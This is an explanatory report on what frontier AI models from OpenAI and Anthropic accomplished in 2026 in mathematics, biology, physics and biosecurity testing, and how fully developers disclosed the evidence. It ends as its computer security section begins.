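# What Frontier AI Systems Have Already Done Outside Mathematics, and What Has Not Been Disclosed

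## What counts as an accomplishment of an AI system, and what counts as disclosed?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time, together with the software that lets it act. The models are large neural networks that companies train on text, code and images, and they can write, calculate and program on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two well-known examples. In 2026 both companies published mathematical results from models that the public could not use, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results raised the wider question of what such models have done in other fields and how much of it their developers have made public.

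Some systems answer one question at a time. Others work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. An agent can also start other copies of the model, called subagents, and give each one part of the task. An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained and may use, but that the public cannot use. Internal use means that a developer's staff use an unreleased model for their own research, code or tests, whether or not it is later released. Nearly all the mathematics described below came from internal use.

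### Accomplishments, capabilities and test scores

In this report, an accomplishment is a real task that an AI system has completed, such as proving a theorem nobody had proved before or finding a flaw in software that people use. A capability is something a system could do if it were asked and well equipped, whether or not anyone has tried. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems whose answers the testers already have, so a high score is evidence of a capability but isn't an accomplishment.

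Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some cases fall between a test and an accomplishment. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems whose authors had already solved them and wanted to see whether AI could. Even a perfect run would have been a test result, though only specialists could have marked it.

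A capability can stay hidden until somebody works to bring it out. This work is called elicitation, and it includes prompting a model, training it, and giving it tools and computing time. Anthropic had published a good example by August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a real attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and refereed one another's work, while Sumner contributed little more than variants of "keep going". The model found that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had established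 before, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

If Sumner had stopped after the 650 failures, a fair-minded observer would have concluded that the model could add nothing to this problem. Anthropic guesses that encouragement helped the model get past its initial scepticism about its own chances. The extra computing time seems at least as plausible a cause, and Anthropic describes no comparison run that would separate the two. Either way, an accomplishment establishes a minimum for a system's capability but not a maximum, and a failed attempt may only show that the attempt was poor.

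### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for an accomplishment is the developer's word. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which is a useful literature search but not a new solution. This kind of error can happen without bad faith, because enthusiastic insiders can misdescribe what their system did and colleagues can repeat it.

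It is better to have an artefact that others can inspect, such as a manuscript, a program, a data set or a log of an agent's steps. For the result on the zeros, Anthropic released the paper, a version that a computer can check, and detailed transcripts of the model's work. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. An artefact helps only to the extent that somebody competent looks at it, and a large enough collection can go unread for a long time.

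Independent reproduction ranks higher. It means that people outside the developer repeat the experiment, rerun the program or recheck the proof, and get the same result. The strongest evidence is an effect confirmed by a party with no stake in the AI system's reputation. For example, a software maker that confirms and repairs a flaw an AI system found in its product has acted on the finding at its own expense and has no reason to flatter the system's developer.

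These grades apply to single claims, and one announcement usually contains several. If an unreleased model finds a proof, outsiders can check the published proof but cannot rerun the model. Claims about how the model found the proof, at what cost and with how much help, therefore often continue to rest on the developer's word alone, even when the theorem is beyond reasonable doubt.

The amount of human help varies widely. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in its October collection came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). People still chose the problems and selected what to publish, and a person edited one of the write-ups for readability. Sumner did a little more, because he refused to accept the first failure, but he contributed almost no mathematics.

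The Riemann proof involved much more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument depends on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits the model with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that many mathematicians now call this arrangement "centaur science". Credit for such a result should go to both the mathematician and the model,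 which did more than fast calculation.

### Four states of disclosure

A company can document an accomplishment well internally without outsiders being able to see it, so disclosure needs its own scale. The most open level is publication with evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, and the company put computer-checkable versions in a public repository. This evidence covered only the results, not the whole experiment. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

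A result counts as claimed without evidence when someone announces it but gives others nothing to check. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it named none of them and gave no date for publication. Some mathematicians objected to these omissions. The claim belonged in this category until the manuscripts appeared on 6 October.

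A result is acknowledged but withheld when its holder says that it exists and that they are withholding it or the evidence for it. Also in September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published three results on the equations of fluid motion from his work with Alpöge, and said he was holding back a fourth because the computer check of its proof had not finished. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, records the reason. This state differs only slightly from the previous one. Buckmaster's fourth result belongs here because he named it and explained the delay, so others knew what to expect and could hold him to it.

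The last state is unacknowledged, meaning the holder has not mentioned the result publicly. Outsiders can give only past examples, such as the Riemann proof, which was unacknowledged for a few days in November between its discovery and its announcement.

A single release can fall into more than one of these states. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. With its October papers, OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and the number of problems it had tried, but withheld the prompts and the name of the model.

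### Why mathematics is a special case

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a program can check. The author, whether a person or an AI system, states a theorem and supplies every step of the argument. A small piece of code, the kernel, tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Subramanian's (2026) MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so the developer's interest in the outcome is much less of a concern.

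Lean can check that an argument proves the theorem written at the top of the file, but it cannot check that this theorem is the famous problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders had written the formal statement well before anyone had a proof to fit to it. Loeffler and Stoll, mathematicians at universities in Switzerland and Germany, describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. In ordinary notation, the statement is that ζ(s) = 0 only when s is a negative even integer or the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

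The kernel could also contain a bug, as Lean has in the past. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages. A mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Few other fields have anything like this. A laboratory result has to be replicated, which takes materials, equipment and often months of work, and if the replication fails, people can still disagree about who made the mistake. In security research, the best evidence that a system can break into a piece of software is a working attack, which anyone who reads it may be able to use. Companies have no safety reason to hide the proofs of most theorems, though there are exceptions because mathematics also underlies encryption. A company's silence can therefore mean different things in different fields.

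### The mathematical record of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all produced by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The same model had produced the company's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. One of the October papers claims to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, by showing that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. On 20 November Alpöge released his proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions.

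Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) does not give a success rate, because a family may contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant enough.

The October papers have been only partly verified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and revised 14 more. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By mid-October, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Most of the collection was therefore available for others to inspect when it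 was published, but had not yet been verified.

The quasi-Riemann result is better verified than the Navier–Stokes solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through its proof in detail, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The Navier–Stokes solution has a full Lean version, but at the start of December mathematicians had not yet verified it as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report relayed by UA.News in *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

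The Riemann proof passed its formal checks in a day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints a statement of 21 November in which the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same raw export of the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers then accepted the export, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis, so there is less public evidence for the generalised one. By 2 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether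 to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. Alpöge chose not to release Claude's account of it in ordinary language, which he described as running to more than 250,000 pages. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the true length is unclear. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs do not qualify. They have a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it matters less for judging what the system did. The hypothesis was open, the files settle it, and the checkers can verify an argument whether or not it is enlightening.

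These results show that developers have had models that could do things well-informed outsiders expected to be years away. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem (the Clay Institute's list of seven) would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The work did not always need much computing power. The average October result took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. It is harder to say how far the unreleased models were ahead of the released ones. An unreleased model and an exceptional mathematician worked on the Riemann proof for six weeks, and the finished files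 do not show how much each contributed.

People disagree about whether any of this carries over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable systems. Understanding AI takes his reading seriously but also considers the possibility that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

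The way the models worked gives some support to the narrower reading. Claude's subagents could test an idea against thousands of known zeros of the zeta function within a working session, so 650 wrong ideas used up only computing time. In a biology laboratory, they might have meant 650 failed experiments. The October collection includes results in computer science and physics, but these are theorems rather than experiments. The mathematical results are probably the best guide to fields where a computer can also check an answer quickly, especially software, and a poor guide to fields where checking requires experiments on cells, materials or people.

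## What have AI systems done in the natural sciences?

AI systems have a much weaker record in the natural sciences than in mathematics. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced results in biology, and OpenAI announced one in theoretical physics. Claude found a pattern in viral DNA that may belong to a useful enzyme, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed proteins that attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Neither result has led to a medicine or a working tool. Outsiders have also disputed the biology results more than the Riemann proof, because biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software used to check mathematical proofs.

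### Claude's enzyme system

Molecular biologists have taken some of their best tools from the conflict between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. The best known, CRISPR, began as a bacterial defence. The bacterium keeps fragments of viral DNA between short repeated sequences and uses RNA copies of those fragments to guide an enzyme that cuts matching DNA. Researchers can aim the enzyme at almost any gene by supplying their own guide.

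Reverse transcriptases, another promising family of enzymes, read an RNA molecule and build the matching DNA. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that some bacteria use them to sense invading viruses and some viruses use them as weapons against other viruses. Anthropic formed a molecular biology team in the spring, and the team's first published discovery came from a search for new reverse transcriptases.

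Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked it to look for "interesting new examples" in databases of billions of gene sequences. The DNA came from the ocean, soil and other habitats. Most of it belongs to microbes and viruses, and scientists know the function of only a fraction of the genes. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, writing their own software. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. They selected 3,500 of these, then narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

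Anthropic said the same analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The agents were fast mainly because there were so many of them. If all 950 ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten working years for one person. The search therefore doesn't show that one copy of the model works faster than an expert.

One of the agents noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sat next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for a protein of unknown purpose. The find attracted so much attention because the repeats somewhat resemble those in CRISPR. The agents then looked for the repeats in existing data. In 2022 researchers had infected a microbe with jumbo phages and catalogued the viral RNA it made. Their raw data showed that the microbe had made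 large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Anthropic's scientists take this as a sign that the reverse transcriptase needs the RNA to work, and they named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

People did all the laboratory experiments. Anthropic said its researchers otherwise contributed only the initial instructions, and that the agents chose which leads to follow. The company's first experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR. But nobody, including the company's own experts, has established what ARTs do (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*).

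Outside biologists were interested but cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, writing on X about a "molecular machine" that might be a new way to edit genes. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. In a speech to the UN Security Council the same day, Amodei called the finding preliminary. That description is fairer, because the finding comes from a preprint and the system has no known function.

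Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years. Mestre had come across the enzymes in 2022 and later worked briefly as a consultant for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 that covers them and lists him as a co-inventor. His group had not yet published its findings. It had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons with the model, and he was concerned that Anthropic might have trained later versions of Claude on them.

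Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase. It says the only new finding is that the enzyme sits beside an array of repeats and may form a system with it. Mestre says his group had found the repeats more than a year earlier, had analysed the same 2022 data, and had told Claude about both.

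Mestre has good evidence that ARTs were not new to science, though this doesn't settle whether Claude found them unaided. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other documents from his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic's reply is consistent with this, because the company denies only that it knew of *published* work. Most likely, several specialists already knew about the system but none had described it in print.

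There is much less evidence that Mestre's work guided the agents, and he doesn't claim to know that it did. He points out that jumbotrons are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random sequences, and that the agents found them suspiciously quickly. The speed seems less suspicious given the 20,000 hours of searching. The overlap in data could also be innocent, since anyone checking whether jumbo phages make a particular RNA would look for an experiment that had recorded it. Mestre acknowledged that "coincidences happen" and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things.

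Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial because they cannot inspect Claude's training data. That data could also have included the patent application without including any user's conversations, since applications normally become public after 18 months. This would explain some familiarity with the enzymes, but it wouldn't explain the repeats unless the application also described them.

Anthropic didn't publish the exact prompts it used. Those prompts and the agents' full logs could show whether the agent found the repeats by routinely checking the DNA around each candidate gene, or went straight to them for no visible reason. Even a log of a routine search would leave some doubt, because a model can use something it learned in training without mentioning it.

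The dispute makes the finding itself more credible. Mestre told CNN that his group's result was "essentially the same finding", so people outside Anthropic have seen the same pattern in the same viruses. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. There is therefore something close to independent confirmation that the repeats exist, although the Copenhagen work has yet to appear in print. No similar evidence supports Anthropic's claim that its AI took the first steps of a discovery "on its own".

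The episode may also affect what scientists are willing to share. Mestre said he was winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. A leading mathematician had already made a similar complaint about OpenAI, after the company announced a solution to a problem he had been working on with its models. Researchers who think an AI company might compete with them have a good reason to keep unpublished work away from its products, even if the company never looks at it.

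Anthropic published a second biology study, on vault particles, on 4 November 2026. Vaults are large, barrel-shaped structures of protein and RNA found in the cells of many animals. Biologists have known about them since the 1980s and still disagree about their purpose. As with the claim about ARTs, a model can find patterns in existing data, but learning what a structure does in a living cell requires experiments.

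### Protein design by the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's main result in biology is about making new proteins. Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids, whose order determines how the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many medicines work because a protein attaches to a target in the body. For example, some cancers use a protein called PD-L1 to evade the immune system, and a drug that attaches to PD-L1 can prevent this.

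Designing a minibinder, a small protein that attaches to a target, usually takes four steps. The researcher first generates a shape that would fit the target, then finds amino acid sequences that should fold into that shape. Next, the researcher uses software to predict whether each sequence will fold and attach, discards most of the candidates, and finally makes and tests the remaining proteins. Each of the first three steps normally has its own specialised AI model, trained on biological data. OpenAI had earlier built such a model, GPT-4b micro, trained on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function.

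On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint, *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which claims that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can do much of this work without specialised models. According to the preprint, the models used only reasoning and code, and did not call on specialised biology models "to generate those designs". A GPT-6 model could write an ordinary program to work out where the parts of a protein should go, or could write down a sequence directly. The claim covers only generating the designs, not the whole process from idea to laboratory.

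The company first tested the models by computer, comparing GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal research model with restricted access to specialised tools and the internet, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. Performance improved with each generation. The internal model matched or beat specialised models on many of the 14 tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

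One set of 30 problems came from MotifBench, a benchmark that involves designing a whole protein around a fixed fragment. In a preliminary analysis, 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model. On 200 problems that specified a protein's overall shape, the internal model scored 18.9%, about level with the specialised model Proteina at 17.1%. GPT-6.2 did best at docking, or predicting how a small molecule will sit against a protein. It was right about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

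These comparisons are less impressive than they look. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so OpenAI's models were not compared with the newest specialised software. Computer tests of protein design also usually score a protein by the shape another program predicts for it, and that prediction may be wrong. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, it wrote that such tests are often of limited value because nobody knows whether better scores lead to better results in the real world.

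The models were poor at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. Biologists measure how closely a predicted structure matches the real one with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right, while random pairs of unrelated proteins score about 0.17 or less. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, which is no better than chance. GPT-6.2 reached 0.26 and the internal model 0.38, while the specialised model ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

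A model could design proteins and yet fail to predict their structure, probably because a designer can choose a simple, regular shape, such as a bundle of coils, and describe it with a little geometry. Prediction is harder because the model has to handle whatever shape evolution produced. OpenAI's researchers could specify how many coils or strands the models should put in a minibinder, and the internal model followed these instructions almost perfectly.

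The laboratory evidence is more valuable, and all of it comes from a pre-release version of GPT-6.2, not from the internal model. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested the proteins. Infobae gives these results:

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Proteins tested | Proteins that attached |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shapes of new minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
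| New sequences for known minibinders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 (13.1%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The test with new minibinders is the hardest of these and the closest to what a drug developer would want. It also relied most on specialised models. GPT-6.2 received the structure of each target with the attachment point marked, and wrote code that generated shapes to fit. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed the sequences. Other specialised models, including Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped identify which candidates were worth making.

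The 10.9% therefore reflects GPT-6.2's shapes, the sequence model and the filters together. A good sequence model can partly make up for a mediocre shape, and a strict filter can remove most of the bad designs before anyone counts them. To find out how much GPT-6.2 contributed, OpenAI would need to run the same sequence model and filters on shapes from another source, such as RFdiffusion or a very simple program, and have the laboratory test those proteins too. OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's in the computer tests.

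The successes were also uneven, with 18 of the 35 attaching to a single target, IL-17A, and only one to TrkA. OpenAI acknowledges that the original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates, but argues that the rates are hard to compare. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI* that teams with stricter shortlists send more promising candidates to the laboratory, and that teams differ in what they count as attachment. This is a fair defence, but it means OpenAI can't use its 10.9% success rate to show that GPT-6.2 is as good as the specialised models.

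In the experiments on sequences, GPT-6.2 did the part of the work that SolubleMPNN had done for the new minibinders. The researchers showed it a known minibinder attached to its target, hid the minibinder's sequence, and asked for a new sequence. The high success rate for MDM2 is less remarkable than it sounds because the model started with a shape that was already known to work. The antibody experiments also began with proteins that attached to their targets, so GPT-6.2 only had to preserve that ability while it changed part of the sequence.

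OpenAI offers evidence that the model wasn't just recalling sequences from its training data. Of the 123 redesigned minibinders that attached, 38 matched the original sequence at only 30–50% of positions. The model also proposed two sequences for a shape that nobody had published, so it couldn't have been reciting known sequences for that shape. The two sequences differed from each other at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attachment.

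The success rate was much lower for unpublished shapes (13.1%) than for MDM2 (85%), as expected if the model relied on memorisation. But the rate for PD-1 was also only about 14%, although its minibinders were already known, so familiarity can't fully explain the difference. Some targets are probably harder than others. Researchers consulted by Nature pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used in training, which makes it hard to distinguish memory from an ability to handle new problems. Proteins such as PD-L1 and VEGF-A are among the most studied in medicine, so the model's training data must have included a great deal of information about them in some form.

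The best outside support for OpenAI's general claim comes from tests of models made by its competitor Anthropic. In early November Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, tested how well language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models outperformed both the other language models and specialised models trained on large collections of protein sequences, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Tu, the Harvard computational biologist Leo Chen and others found that Claude could also carry out a key stage of structure prediction. General-purpose models have therefore probably learned a fair amount of protein biology from ordinary training. Outsiders still cannot repeat the tests of OpenAI's internal model, which scored best in the preprint.

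Specialised models still seem better for anyone who wants a working protein. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign earlier in 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 ran the specialised tools themselves. They designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement after the first prompt, and more than 20% of the designs attached. The rate for single targets ranged from zero to 90%. Most of these targets were common in earlier studies, and the two companies chose and filtered their candidates differently, so we can't tell which model is better at biology by comparing the 20% and 10.9% rates.

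Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins in an automated laboratory, expects most future work to follow this second pattern, with a general model planning the campaign, specialised models making the designs, and an automated laboratory measuring them. Adaptyv Bio has an interest in this forecast because it sells the laboratory measurements, but others in the field say similar things. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to stay ahead on most individual tasks. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said her team's work proves the approach is possible, but that key stages still need specialised systems.

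A protein can attach perfectly to its target without changing what the target does, so it may not be useful. OpenAI says that researchers would still have to find out how selective and stable the proteins designed by GPT-6.2 are, and what effects they have in living things. Most potential drugs fail at this stage, which these designs have not reached.

### The Standard Model on a lattice

The physics result is closer to the mathematics in the previous section than to the biology. The Standard Model describes all known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by starting from particles that don't interact and adding corrections one at a time. This works very well when the forces are weak, but it doesn't completely define the theory, because the full series of corrections doesn't add up to a definite answer.

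A lattice definition avoids this problem by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. Every quantity then becomes a very large but ordinary calculation, and physicists approximate the real world more closely by making the grid finer. They have used this method for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, since the 1970s.

The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, is much harder. It acts on left-handed particles but not right-handed ones, where handedness describes how a particle's spin relates to its motion. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under broad assumptions, every left-handed particle on a lattice has a right-handed partner subject to the same forces, but no such partners exist in nature. Physicists have proposed several ways around the theorem, but none has won general acceptance for the whole Standard Model.

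On 15 November 2026 OpenAI announced what it called a candidate for such a definition. On its *Science* page, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, its flagship released model, with having "helped turn the idea into a detailed proof". This claim is modest by the standards of the year. It suggests that the idea existed first and the model helped work it out, much as Claude did for Alpöge.

Even a version in Lean would not settle whether the theory on the grid becomes the Standard Model as the grid gets finer, with the right particles and no unwanted partners. Unlike the mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof, physicists have no agreed formal statement of what would count as success here. OpenAI calls the result a "candidate", which leaves lattice theorists to judge it. Until they have checked the argument, it deserves about as much confidence as an unchecked manuscript from the October collection.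 If correct, it would put an existing theory on a firmer footing without any new measurement, so it would not be a discovery about nature in the way that a new enzyme is.

Scientists outside the companies may soon supply more of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI expanded a programme that offers 200,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. On the same day it published a survey of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT. The survey covers self-reported productivity, which is weak evidence of whether the models have discovered anything.

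### Help with dangerous biology

The same abilities could help someone cause harm, so developers and outside groups test whether models would be useful for making biological weapons. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Uplift is hard to measure because a model can give detailed information about a laboratory method and still be of little use to a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples.

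In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the most direct test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to complete a series of procedures in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

This is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% range for the models' effect, from about nine percentage points worse to about six points better. An effect at the top of that range would nearly double a novice's chance of success, so the trial cannot rule out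 a fairly large benefit. Because almost everybody failed the task, researchers also can't learn much from the success rates about whether the models helped people get further than they would have alone.

The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced several times. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Laboratory trials take months to run and more months to analyse, so any published result will describe models that are already out of date.

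Developers have to make decisions about new models much sooner than that, and Anthropic uses thresholds to do so. CB-1 covers serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This doesn't contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, since Opus 5.5 is a much newer model and the finding is a judgement, based on many kinds of evidence, about what the model could help someone do. It doesn't mean that anyone has used the model to make a weapon.

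Companies publish such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A card typically lists the tests and scores and compares the scores with those of earlier models or human experts. It may also summarise the opinions of specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Some developers also let outside groups test a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test with the filters that normally block hazardous questions turned off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before. It also did well on longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools.

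Cards and reports of this kind usually leave out the hazardous questions, the model's answers and full transcripts of the sessions. These omissions are better justified than most corporate secrecy, because detailed evidence that a model can help with a weapon would itself be an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. But without these details, readers have to trust the testers about how difficult the questions were and how useful the answers would be to someone in a laboratory.

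Even the published scores need careful interpretation. In another assessment, SecureBio compared a pre-release model with Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which had refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the tests. Both did better than the new model on the questions they answered, so counting every refusal as a mistake would have understated their knowledge. SecureBio corrected for this, but the correction is imperfect because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses.

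Outsiders can partly check the scores using SecureBio's reports, but they can't check the threshold decisions in the same way. No benchmark score marks the point at which a model begins to offer serious help with a weapon, so Anthropic had to weigh the results and decide. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent its statement that Opus 5.5 reached CB-1. Its statement that the model fell short of CB-2 is more convenient for the company, and the evidence needed to test it is also the most dangerous to publish.

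## What have they done in computer security?

Outside mathematics, AI systems have accomplished the most in computer security. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI found serious flaws in the Firefox browser and in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The maintainers of Firefox and Linux have fixed many of them.

The evidence is better than in biology because a computer can check much of the work. If an AI system produces a possible method for taking over a machine, its developers can test it on a spare machine. It is much harder to check whether an AI system could break into a company that is watching for intruders, so the evidence for that is weaker.

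### Finding, confirming and repairing a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. A zero-day vulnerability is one that has no fix when someone finds or uses it.

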